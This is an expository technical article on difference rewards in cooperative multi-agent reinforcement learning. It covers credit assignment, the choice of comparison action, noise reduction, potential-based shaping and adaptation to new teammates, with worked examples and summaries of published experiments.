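# Difference rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, for assigning credit and for correcting value estimates when teammates change

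## Shared rewards, credit and changing teammates

A difference reward is a training signal for teams of learning agents. It equals the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if one particular agent had acted otherwise. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed it in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* because agents that share a single team score have trouble working out what each of them added. Since 2025, researchers have also applied the subtraction to the problem of an agent that trained with one set of partners and then has to work with another.

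### The decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls tasks "cooperative" when all agents share a single reward.

When every agent can see the whole situation, the usual model is a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each discrete step, the world is in some state $s$. On a grid, for example, the state lists where every agent and object is. Each of $N$ agents simultaneously chooses an action $a^i$, and these choices form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$. The world then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. These probabilities are the dynamics of the task. Every agent receives the same number,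 the team reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability with which it takes each action in each state, and the joint policy $\pi$ is the collection of these. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.60. The action value $Q$ is the expected discounted sum of team rewards after the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ from then on:

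$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \mathbf{a}_0=\mathbf{a}\right]$$

Many methods estimate $Q$ from experience and then prefer the actions with high estimates, so errors in the estimates can lead agents to choose worse actions.

Having a single controller choose the joint action is usually impractical because there are too many joint actions. The wildfire simulator built for *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) has eight agents with 20 actions each, which makes 25.6 billion joint actions. Each agent therefore usually follows its own policy. Often it also sees only part of the state and must act on its observation history, which makes the best joint policy far harder to find. Amato puts the worst-case complexity at essentially doubly exponential, compared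 with polynomial for a single controller that sees the full state. Agents face the same difficulty with a shared reward whether they see all of the state or only part of it.

### The same pay for useful and idle agents

The credit assignment problem is working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team reward. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with two agents that gather objects on a grid. Both agents receive a reward of 1 when either collects an object. Suppose Agent 1 steps onto an object while Agent 2 steps into an empty cell, and at the next step the roles swap. Both agents receive 1 each time, so Agent 2 cannot tell from its rewards which of its steps was useful.

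An agent can learn from a shared reward by averaging out its teammates' behavior over many repetitions, but it needs more repetitions in a larger team. Suppose nine teammates each independently collect an object on a given step with probability one half. Their total has a standard deviation of 1.5 objects, and a tenth agent must detect its own contribution of at most one object despite that variation. With 99 such teammates, the standard deviation is about 5, and the agent needs eleven times as many trials for the same precision. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, describe this as a signal-to-noise problem, in which each agent has difficulty discerning "the echo of its behavior" in the team's score.

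The difference reward takes the teammates' share out by subtraction. In its simplest form, for agent $i$,

$$D^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i}, c^i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ denotes the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c^i$ is the comparison action that replaces the one $i$ took. In the foraging example, the comparison action can be standing still, but other choices are possible and the choice matters.

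Take the step in which Agent 1 collects and Agent 2 does not. Had Agent 1 stood still, the team would have received nothing, so $D^1 = 1 - 0 = 1$. Had Agent 2 stood still, the team would have received 1 anyway, so $D^2 = 1 - 1 = 0$. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

| What happens in the step | Team reward | $D^1$ | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 collects an object, Agent 2 does not | 1 | 1 | 0 |
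| Agent 2 collects an object, Agent 1 does not | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each collects a different object | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both step onto the same object | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two agents together earned 1, but each gets a difference reward of 0 because the team would still have earned 1 if either one had stayed away. A difference reward measures how much the team reward changes when one agent changes and the rest stay the same. It does not divide the team reward into shares. For the tenth agent above, it is exactly 1 or 0 whatever the other nine do, provided that none of them is after the same object.

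Within a single step, the subtraction cannot pull agents away from the team's goal. The second term does not depend on the action agent $i$ took, so any action that improves $D^i$ also improves the team reward, as Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. This property is called alignment, and individual rewards that a designer writes by hand often lack it. For example, an agent rewarded only for the objects it picks up gains nothing by clearing a path for its partner.

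The argument is weaker over several steps. Suppose the agent does clear the path, and its partner later walks down it and collects an object. The comparison at that later step starts from a state in which the path is already clear, so removing the first agent's current action changes nothing, and its difference reward is 0. The sum of one-step difference rewards can therefore miss an agent's help when the reward comes through a teammate's later action. Wolpert and Tumer's broader 1999 definition scored entire histories. In the version they proved to be aligned, a fixed null value replaces everything the agent's behaviour influences, including its teammates' later actions. That version is safer but requires much more knowledge of who influences what.

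### New partners are new dynamics

Now hold the partners' policies fixed and look at the task from one agent's side. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, call this agent the learner; it is the only one whose behaviour the designer controls. The learner chooses $a^i$, the partners act according to their joint policy $\pi^{-i}$, and the world moves on. Averaging over the partners' choices gives

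$$\tilde{p}(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(\mathbf{a}^{-i} \mid s)\; p\big(s' \mid s, (a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i})\big)$$

This depends only on the state and the learner's own action, so the learner is in an ordinary single-agent decision process, with its partners as part of the dynamics. Nigam and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a fixed team is equivalent to solving that process.

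Replace the partners and $\tilde{p}$ changes. Say the grid holds red and yellow objects, and the learner trained with a partner that always goes for red. Whenever the learner waited, the red objects disappeared one by one and reward came in. The new partner prefers yellow. The learner waits in the same state as before, and this time the red objects stay where they are. The payment rule is the same as ever, 1 per object. Since anyone can read the foraging reward off the change of state, by counting the objects that have gone, the whole change sits in the transitions. (In a task where the reward depends on partners' actions that leave no trace in the next state, the learner's average reward for a given action shifts too, even though $r$ is the same function of the joint action.)

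The source team is the group of partners the learner trains with, and the new team is the group it meets afterwards. Teammate shift is the resulting change in how the world responds to the learner. It matters because an action value is a sum over future states, and the learner estimated that value from futures the source team helped to produce.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners one has not trained or agreed a plan with. Stone and colleagues posed it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Mirsky and colleagues characterise the problem by three assumptions: the team cannot coordinate beforehand, the learner cannot change its teammates' policies, and everyone shares a common objective. Their example is a drop-in soccer match among strangers, where a player may guess that a fast teammate is a good striker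 but cannot assign roles before the match. Teammates may also have their own goals, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the partners act under shared rewards. This definition fits difference rewards better because they start from a single team reward.

In zero-shot coordination, an agent must work with new partners without any further learning. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show why good training results are a poor predictor of success with new partners. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever they earn 1 point, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and earns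 1.0. Two strangers who both aim for a 1-point lever cannot agree on which one, so they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one both can single out, but agents that train together to maximise their own score never settle on it.

Researchers use the term in different ways. Hu and colleagues assume that the partners have also prepared to meet strangers. Nigam and colleagues assume only that each partner follows some fixed policy, possibly a poor one, that the learner does not know. Their learner may train with several source teams but must then act in the new team without further training. Work that applies difference rewards to new partners uses this second sense.

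### From collectives to new partners

Wolpert and Tumer originally wanted to run large distributed systems, such as communication networks or constellations of satellites, with little or no central control. They asked what private reward each agent should pursue so that its own success would raise the score of the whole system. This problem had little to do with unfamiliar teammates. They called their answer the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world's score with the score of a world in which the agent "had never existed". In 2001 they added the "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action.

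In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, an early test of difference rewards, Wolpert and Tumer had 60 agents each choose which nights of the week to visit a bar, where an evening was dull with too few guests and unpleasant with too many. They ran six variants, in which agents attended from one to six nights a week, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In all six, agents did poorly when their reward was the total enjoyment and well when it was a difference reward with the average action as the comparison. When the comparison was instead a guest who came every night, results were poor in the variants where agents attended only a few nights. The bar problem suits difference rewards because the subtraction can be computed exactly from the total attendance on each night, but even here a badly chosen comparison can remove their advantage.

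Versions with deep neural networks followed from 2018, when Foerster and colleagues published COMA. COMA avoids extra simulation by using a critic, a network that predicts values and is used only during training. It takes the critic's value for the action the agent chose and subtracts the average value over the actions the agent might have chosen. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues returned to subtracting rewards in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), because they considered a reward function easier to learn than a value function. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to language models, giving each model credit according to how the team's result changes without it.

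All of this work concerns training within one team. In October 2025, Nigam and colleagues extended the approach to new teammates. They used difference rewards to help a learner choose, moment by moment, among policies it had learned with earlier teams.

The same subtraction is now used both to assign credit, so that the number an agent receives matches what its action changed, and to correct the learner's values when its partners change. There is reason to doubt that it does either correctly. Moghaddasi found that critics can predict a team's return well and still give individual actions the wrong amount of credit. When partners change, even a difference reward that is exact at every step leaves part of the problem unsolved, because its discounted sum still runs over states that the source team helped bring about. Nigam and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no guarantee of improvement.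 They hypothesise that values emphasising the learner's own contribution will degrade less when partners change than values built on the whole team's reward.

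## Choosing the action to compare with

Every difference reward subtracts a comparison term from the team reward:

$$D^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - b^i(s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})$$

The term $b^i$ is the reward the team would have received with something else in place of agent $i$'s action, and the designer has to decide what that something is. Take an agent on a grid that can stand still or step in one of four directions. A teammate collects an object in this step whatever the agent does, and a step to the right would collect another. The team reward is therefore 2 if the agent steps right and 1 if it does anything else. The agent's current policy steps right 90% of the time and otherwise stands still. Four common comparisons give these results:

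| Comparison | $b^i$ | Value of $b^i$ here | $D^i$ for stepping right | $D^i$ for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still (a default action $c^i$) | $r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},c^i))$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent removed | $r(s_{-i},\mathbf{a}^{-i})$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over its own policy | $\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b))$ | 1.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Uniform average over its actions | $\frac{1}{\lvert A^i\rvert}\sum_{b} r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b))$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

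$s_{-i}$ is the state with agent $i$ removed, and $A^i$ is the agent's set of actions. In every row, stepping right earns 1 more than any other action. The comparisons differ in how much computation they need and how much noise they leave, and over several steps they can lead to different behaviour.

### Standing still, absent or average

Comparing with a fixed action, such as standing still, takes the least computation because it needs only one extra evaluation of the reward. The difference between the two rewards is how much the agent's move added compared with doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer's wonderful life utility uses a replacement action that is fixed in advance and can be something the agent could never do. In their bar problem, every guest has to attend at least one night, but a guest's choice can be compared with staying at home.

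Removing the agent often gives the same difference reward as having it stand still, but the results can differ when the agent's body gets in a teammate's way. Suppose the agent stands still in a narrow corridor and blocks a teammate who would otherwise collect an object worth 1. The agent's difference reward is 0 if the comparison is standing still, but $0 - 1 = -1$ if the comparison is removal, because the teammate would then collect the object. Language models in a team have no obvious equivalent of standing still, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses removal.

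Removal can also make the arithmetic very short. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach. A section with $x$ agents adds $h(x) = x e^{-x/7}$ to the team reward, which is highest at seven agents. Taking one agent away changes only the section it is on, so

$$D^i = h(x) - h(x-1)$$

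With 20 agents on a section, each gets a reward of −0.11. With 72, each gets −0.0003, because one more agent does almost no harm to a section that is already badly overcrowded. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. This is hard for agents to find when their reward depends only on their own section.

Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that it is often unclear which default action to choose. Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility avoids the choice by averaging over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by its policy. This requires a reward evaluation for every alternative action, as well as the agent's current action probabilities. Those probabilities change as soon as the agent starts learning from the new signal, so the average becomes out of date. Wolpert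 and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem.

Wolpert and Tumer avoided this problem by treating every action as equally likely. They also replaced the average of the rewards with the reward for an average action, which here is a guest who attends one seventh of every night. These rewards are equal only if the reward is linear in the agent's action, but Wolpert and Tumer expected the approximation to be good for smooth rewards. When guests chose one night a week, teams that used this fractional guest quickly reached the best possible enjoyment, while teams that used the stay-at-home guest reached somewhat less. The fractional guest also worked over a wider range of exploration settings. However, it requires each agent to know the attendance on all seven nights, while the stay-at-home guest requires only the attendance on the nights that the agent attended.

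### Why the ranking of actions survives

Fix the state and the teammates' actions, and let $x$ and $y$ be any two actions of agent $i$. Then

$$D^i(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},x)) - D^i(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},y)) = r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},x)) - b^i - r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},y)) + b^i = r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},x)) - r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},y))$$

The comparison term cancels because it is the same number for both actions, so subtracting it changes neither the ranking of the agent's actions nor the gaps between them. This still holds after averaging over what the teammates might do, since they choose at the same moment and cannot react to $x$ or $y$ within the step. The proof requires only that $b^i$ not depend on the agent's own action, so even a poorly chosen comparison is aligned for one step.

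The average over the agent's own policy needs some care. It does not depend on the action the agent happened to draw, but it does depend on the probabilities from which it drew. If the agent follows its policy, its expected difference reward is

$$\sum_{a}\pi^i(a\mid s)\,r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},a)) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)) = 0$$

for every policy, good or bad. An algorithm that let the average move along with the policy would have nothing to improve. Learning methods therefore hold the average fixed while they compute each update.

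Alignment only covers changes by one agent at a time. A joint action is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can improve on it by changing its own action alone. Within one step, the team reward and the difference rewards have the same equilibria, including the bad ones. In the lever game, suppose both players pull the lever worth 0.9. If either switches alone, the pair earns nothing, so each player's difference reward is higher if it stays. The pair would earn 1 by switching together to the same better lever, but comparisons that change one agent's action at a time can't show this.

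### How much noise the subtraction removes

Let the team reward be a sum of $N$ independent contributions, $r = x_1 + \dots + x_N$, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Variances of independent quantities add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = N\sigma^2, \qquad \frac{\text{variance from the other agents}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{(N-1)\sigma^2}{N\sigma^2} = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 100 agents, 99% of the variation in the reward an agent receives comes from the others. If the difference reward compares the agent's action with a default action that would have contributed a fixed amount $c$, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves $D^i = x_i - c$. The variance of $D^i$ is $\sigma^2$, which comes entirely from the agent's own contribution.

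In the earlier example, the total number of objects collected by the agent's 99 teammates had a standard deviation of about 5. The agent has to try an action about 400 times to estimate the action's average team reward with a standard error of 0.25, but it needs only one trial with the difference reward.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, measure this property as "learnability". For two actions of an agent, they divide the gap between the expected rewards by the standard deviation that other agents' behaviour causes. If the reward is aligned, the gap is the same whichever comparison action is used. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* also notes that the numerators are identical and the gain comes from a much smaller denominator.

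When contributions interact, some noise stays behind, and its size depends on the comparison. The bar problem shows how. Enjoyment on a night with $x$ guests has the same form as $h(x)$ on the beach. If a guest attends only night $d$ and the comparison is staying at home, the other nights cancel and the guest receives $h(x_d) - h(x_d - 1)$. If the comparison is a guest who comes every night, night $d$ itself cancels, because the guest was there in both cases. What remains is

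$$D^i = \sum_{k \neq d}\big[h(x_k) - h(x_k + 1)\big]$$

The guest's reward now contains only the terms for the six nights it did not attend. The reward is still aligned, but it varies with the choices of everyone who came on those nights. This explains why Wolpert and Tumer got poor results from comparing with a guest who attends every night when agents attended few nights, and good results when agents attended six, since only one night then remains in the sum.

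Of all the terms that don't depend on the agent's own action, a weighted average of the reward over that action leaves the least noise when subtracted. If each action $a$ has weight $f(a)$, subtracting $b^i$ leaves a weighted variance of $\sum_a f(a)\,\mathrm{Var}\big[r(a,\mathbf{a}^{-i}) - b^i(\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big]$ over the teammates' actions. This is smallest when $b^i = \sum_a f(a)\,r(a,\mathbf{a}^{-i})$, up to an added constant, because a weighted average is the number with the smallest weighted squared distance from a set of values. Subtracting this average gives the aristocrat utility when the weights are the agent's own action probabilities.

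Tumer and Wolpert tested the prediction on a collection of faulty sensors. Each agent decided whether to include one sensor, and the team tried to bring the chosen sensors' average error as close to zero as possible. Results were averaged over 1,000 runs of 200 steps. With 100 agents, those that learned from the team reward did poorly, while those that used the aristocrat utility did best and beat a greedy search. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat teams' error was up to twenty times smaller than the greedy search's. As the number of sensors rose, the wonderful life utility's results improved only about as fast as those from choosing sensors at random. The better comparison therefore mattered more in larger teams, at least in a one-step task with an exactly known reward.

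### Redundant agents, joint tasks and settled policies

A difference reward can have low noise and still misrepresent how much each agent contributed. Devlin and colleagues also tested agents that observe points of interest on a grid, where only the best observation of each point counts. If two agents are beside the same point worth 5, each gets $5 - 5 = 0$, like the two foragers on one object, even though the team would lose all 5 if both left.

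That can happen when they learn simultaneously. Suppose there is a second point nearby, worth 1. If one agent moves there, the team reward rises to 6 and that agent's difference reward is 1, so each agent has a reason to leave while the other stays. If both leave in the same step, the team reward drops to 1 and both difference rewards are 0 again. The difference rewards are still aligned with the team reward, since either agent's move would have raised the team reward if the other had stayed.

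Jobs that need several agents cause the opposite problem. Suppose two agents earn a team reward of 1 if they lift a box together and 0 otherwise. When both lift, removing either one makes the reward 0, so each receives a credit of $1 - 0 = 1$. The credits add up to 2, twice the team reward. This does no harm in training, because each agent could have spoiled the lift, but it would mislead anyone who used the credits to divide up a payment.

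The lone lifter is harder to help because its difference reward is $0 - 0 = 0$, the same as for an agent that does nothing. The reward doesn't indicate that the lifter was halfway to success. If a task needs three agents and each tries the right action 5% of the time, all three do so together once in 8,000 steps on average.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imagined partners instead of removing a real one. With $n$ copies of agent $i$ placed beside it, the signal is

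$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{r(\text{team with } n \text{ extra copies of } i) - r(\text{team})}{n}$$

Suppose a point is worth 9 when three rovers observe it at once, ignoring distances. A rover waiting there alone gains nothing from one copy of itself, but two copies complete the group, so it receives $(9-0)/2 = 4.5$. If a second real rover arrives, each needs only one copy and receives 9. When a third arrives, extra copies add nothing, so each rover receives the ordinary difference reward, which is also 9. The method computes both the ordinary reward and the reward with copies, and uses the ordinary one unless copies would give more. If they would, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises.

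The one-step proof does not cover D++, because the term with the copies depends on the agent's own action. Suppose the lone rover could instead observe a nearby point that needs only one rover and is worth 3. Going there would earn the team 3 now and give the rover a difference reward of 3, while waiting would earn the team nothing but give the rover 4.5 under D++. D++ rewards agents for taking positions that would be valuable with help, so it is useful only if that help is likely to come.

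In Rahmattalabi and colleagues' exploration tasks, 12 robots learned to observe ten points, each of which needed three robots at once in one version and six in another. D++ outperformed both the team reward and ordinary difference rewards. Copies are less useful when a point needs robots of different kinds, since more robots of the same kind can never complete the group. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, by Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, therefore lets each agent learn which types of imagined partner tend to produce a reward. This outperformed choosing partners at random by over 40%, and it continued to work with up to 15 robot types, while random choice deteriorated quickly.

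The average over the agent's own policy has a weakness that appears once the agent has made up its mind. A deterministic policy takes a single action $a^*$ with probability 1, so the average is the reward for $a^*$ itself:

$$D^i = r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},a^*)) - 1 \cdot r(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},a^*)) = 0$$

This holds at every step, whether the policy is excellent or terrible. It does little damage during training, because an agent that is still exploring sometimes tries another action and finds out how it compares. But evaluating a finished policy this way gives zero for every value. A uniform average avoids this. In the grid example at the start of this section, it gives the useful step 0.8 however settled the policy is. However, it also counts actions no sensible agent would take, which is harmless over one step but can be a serious problem over many.

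### A door opened for a teammate

Over several steps, an agent learns from the discounted sum of its difference rewards:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t D^i_t = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t\, b^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}^{-i}_t)$$

At the first step, the comparison term does not depend on the agent's action, as before. At later steps it depends on $s_t$, which the agent's earlier actions helped to determine. The second sum therefore varies with the agent's choices, so it does not cancel when we compare them.

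Suppose an agent can either pick up a crumb worth 0.2 or open a door. If it opens the door, its teammate walks through at the next step and collects an object worth 1. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and we compare each action with standing still.

| Agent's choice | Discounted team reward | Discounted comparison terms | Sum of difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
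| Take the crumb | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

As with the path cleared for a partner, the help is already in place when the reward arrives, so the comparison term subtracts the door's full value. The agent therefore learns to take the crumb, which leaves the team 0.7 worse off.

The agent keeps credit for its own later actions better than for those of its teammates. If it walks towards an object and picks it up, the collecting step earns a positive difference reward, because standing still at that moment would have lost the object. The walk also gets credit, because the sum of difference rewards that follows it includes this later reward.

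Comparing with an average over the agent's own policy removes even this. By the calculation above, the expected difference reward is zero at every later step, so the expected sum equals the current step's difference reward. An agent that learned from exact values of this sum would ignore how its actions affect later rewards. Castellini and colleagues, who use such sums in their method Dr.Reinforce, give a proof that the comparison terms leave the expected learning update unchanged. But the proof moves all these terms outside the sum over the agent's current action. This is valid for the current term but generally invalid for later ones, because their states depend on that action.

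Comparing an agent's action with the uniform average over its possible actions can make the agent seek out danger. For example, suppose that at a cliff edge one of five moves gives the team a reward of −100 and the others give 0. The average is −20, so the agent gets a difference reward of +20 for each step it stays at the edge without jumping. On safe ground it gets 0. If it maximises the discounted sum of difference rewards, it will therefore go to the edge and stay there.

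One remedy is to compare over the whole episode. If the agent is absent from the start, nobody opens the door, and the comparison is 0 for both choices. Opening the door then earns 0.9 and the crumb 0.2, which ranks them correctly. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) notes that difference rewards give unbiased learning updates if one can evaluate the full counterfactual return exactly, but that this takes a lot of computation. Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 definition avoids the problem in a similar way because it covers whole histories, and *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes it as easy to approximate for the bar problem.

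A more limited approach credits influence directly. Gonzalez, Viswanathan and Tumer developed D-Indirect, which rewards an agent for both its direct and indirect effects on the team's result. It clearly outperformed the standard difference reward in a simulated shepherding task, where agents affect the result only by influencing the flock. *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic* (Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, 2025) continued this work on crediting agents for the actions of teammates they influenced.

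### Potentials that cancel over time

Extra rewards can go wrong with a single agent too. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a small bonus for staying balanced, and learned to ride in circles instead of towards its destination. Potential-based reward shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent

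$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When one adds these up with discounting, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and all but the first cancel:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

In tasks that end, the final potential must be zero. The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, so its ranking of plans stays the same. With several agents, shaping can change which equilibrium they reach, but the set of equilibria stays the same.

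Devlin and colleagues combined this with difference rewards in two ways. In one, "Counterfactual as Potential" (CaP), the potential of a state is the reward the team would get there without agent $i$. The agent receives the team reward plus the discounted change in that potential. In the door problem, the agent's total is 0.9 for opening the door and 0.2 for the crumb, each minus the same starting potential, so the agent opens the door. However, the cancellation also leaves all of the teammates' later rewards, and the noise in them, in the agent's total.

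Their other method, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential to the ordinary difference reward. It preserves the equilibria of the difference-reward game, which may not be those of the team's game. Devlin and colleagues infer from an earlier proof that the two sets of equilibria must differ in some task, and the door problem is an example.

They ran each experiment 30 times. On the beach with a single step, ordinary difference rewards did better than the team reward, and DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. CaP beat the plain team reward there, but not a team reward with a good hand-written potential. When episodes lasted five steps, CaP beat both. Difference rewards did less well on the observation task, where they only matched a selfish reward for each agent's own observations on a 10-by-10 grid and did worse than it on a 100-by-100 grid. Adding a potential that drew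 agents away from the centre improved the difference-reward agents by 196% on the larger grid, and they then outperformed all the others.

DRiP therefore performed best in every test, even though it lacks the guarantee that CaP has. But much of DRiP's success came from the designers' knowledge. In the beach problem, they wrote a potential that assigned particular agents to particular sections, close to the best arrangement. A badly chosen potential made the final result worse.

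### Trading credit against bias

Li and colleagues connected the two kinds of reward and added a parameter for moving between them. The potential is $\bar r^i_t$, the team reward at step $t$ averaged over agent $i$'s own policy with the teammates' actions held fixed. This gives the shaped reward $r_t + \gamma \bar r^i_{t+1} - \bar r^i_t$. The later comparison terms cancel in the discounted sum, leaving the team's return minus $\bar r^i_t$. Because $\bar r^i_t$ does not depend on the agent's current action, the expected learning update is unbiased.

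Applying the same shaping again subtracts the next step's comparison as well. After $k$ rounds, the return is

$$G^{(k)}_{i,t} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\gamma^l r_{t+l} - \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\,\bar r^i_{t+l}$$

This is the plain team return at $k=0$ and approaches the sum of difference rewards as $k$ goes to infinity. Each additional round removes more of the teammates' noise and adds more of what Li and colleagues call policy bias. Part of that bias is estimation error, because the averages come from a learned reward model whose mistakes accumulate. The rest is the door problem, which starts at $k=2$ and would remain even with a perfect model. It disappears only if the agents' actions do not affect future states.

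Li and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound loosens by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from $k=1$ to $k=2$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 198, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound therefore suggests that raising $k$ can increase the shortfall, but it is too loose to estimate by how much. Li and colleagues add that the bound does not mean the resulting policy will be poor.

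In place of a whole number of rounds, their Difference Advantage Estimation (DAE) blends all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The blend has a simple form:

$$G^{(\beta)}_{i,t} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\gamma^l\left(r_{t+l} - \beta^{\,l+1}\,\bar r^i_{t+l}\right)$$

The current step gets a comparison term at weight $\beta$, the next at $\beta^2$, and so on. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the team return and $\beta=1$ the difference rewards. To reduce noise further, Li and colleagues add a learned state value $V$, the expected return from a state, and a second factor $\lambda$ that limits how far ahead the estimate relies on sampled rewards:

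$$A^{\mathrm{DAE}}_{i,t} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\left(r_{t+l} - \beta^{\,l+1}\,\bar r^i_{t+l} + \gamma V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l}\right)$$

In the door problem, the advantage of the door over the crumb under $G^{(\beta)}$ is $0.9(1-\beta^2) - 0.2$. This is the correct 0.7 at $\beta=0$ and falls to 0.38 at $\beta=0.6$. At $\beta=0.9$ it is −0.03, so the agent takes the crumb. Setting $\beta$ slightly below 1 may therefore not be enough when help leads to reward immediately. Help that leads to reward much later loses less of its credit, because $\beta^{\,l+1}$ is smaller by then.

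The experiments follow this pattern, with five training runs per setting. In a game with 16 agents and 16 steps, only one agent's action counted at each step and no action affected the future. The policy shift was therefore zero, and the highest values of $\beta$ did best. In three tasks, three to five simulated agents had to cover landmarks, form a line, or form a regular shape. Agents trained with $\beta=1$ learned quickly at first, but usually ended up doing worse than those trained with $\beta=0.95$, and sometimes worse than those trained with the plain team return.

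Setting $\beta=1$ made learning unstable and performed poorly on all nine maps tested from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles between teams of units. The best values of $\beta$ were 0.6 on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to estimation error, since rewards in these battles are difficult to predict. The landmark tasks are better evidence for the policy shift, because their reward follows directly from the agents' positions and a network can easily learn it.

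## Computing the difference from a simulator, a reward model or a critic

The environment gives the team its reward at every step, but not the reward the team would have received if one agent had acted differently, so designers have to compute or estimate the second reward. This is easy if they know the reward formula. If they don't, they can rerun a simulator, train a model of the reward, or train a critic. Each of these options requires less knowledge of the task than the one before it but is more prone to error.

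### Using a known reward formula

If the designer can write $r(s,\mathbf{a})$ as a program, the comparison term takes one more call to it, with the same state and teammates' actions but a different action for the agent. Castellini and colleagues designed Dr.Reinforce for this case. It modifies REINFORCE, a standard method in which agents play a whole episode and then make each action they took more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. Dr.Reinforce replaces the team's return with the discounted sum of the agent's own difference rewards:

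$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Delta G^i_t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t), \qquad \Delta G^i_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\gamma^l D^i_{t+l}$$

Here $\theta^i$ is the parameters of the agent's policy, usually the weights of a neural network, $\alpha$ scales the update, and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi^i$ is the direction that most quickly raises the log probability of the action taken, so the update makes that action more likely when $\Delta G^i_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

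Dr.Reinforce compares the reward for each action with the average reward under the agent's own policy, so it needs the reward for every action the agent could have taken. Eight agents with five actions each need 40 reward evaluations per step, or 32 if they reuse the reward they received.

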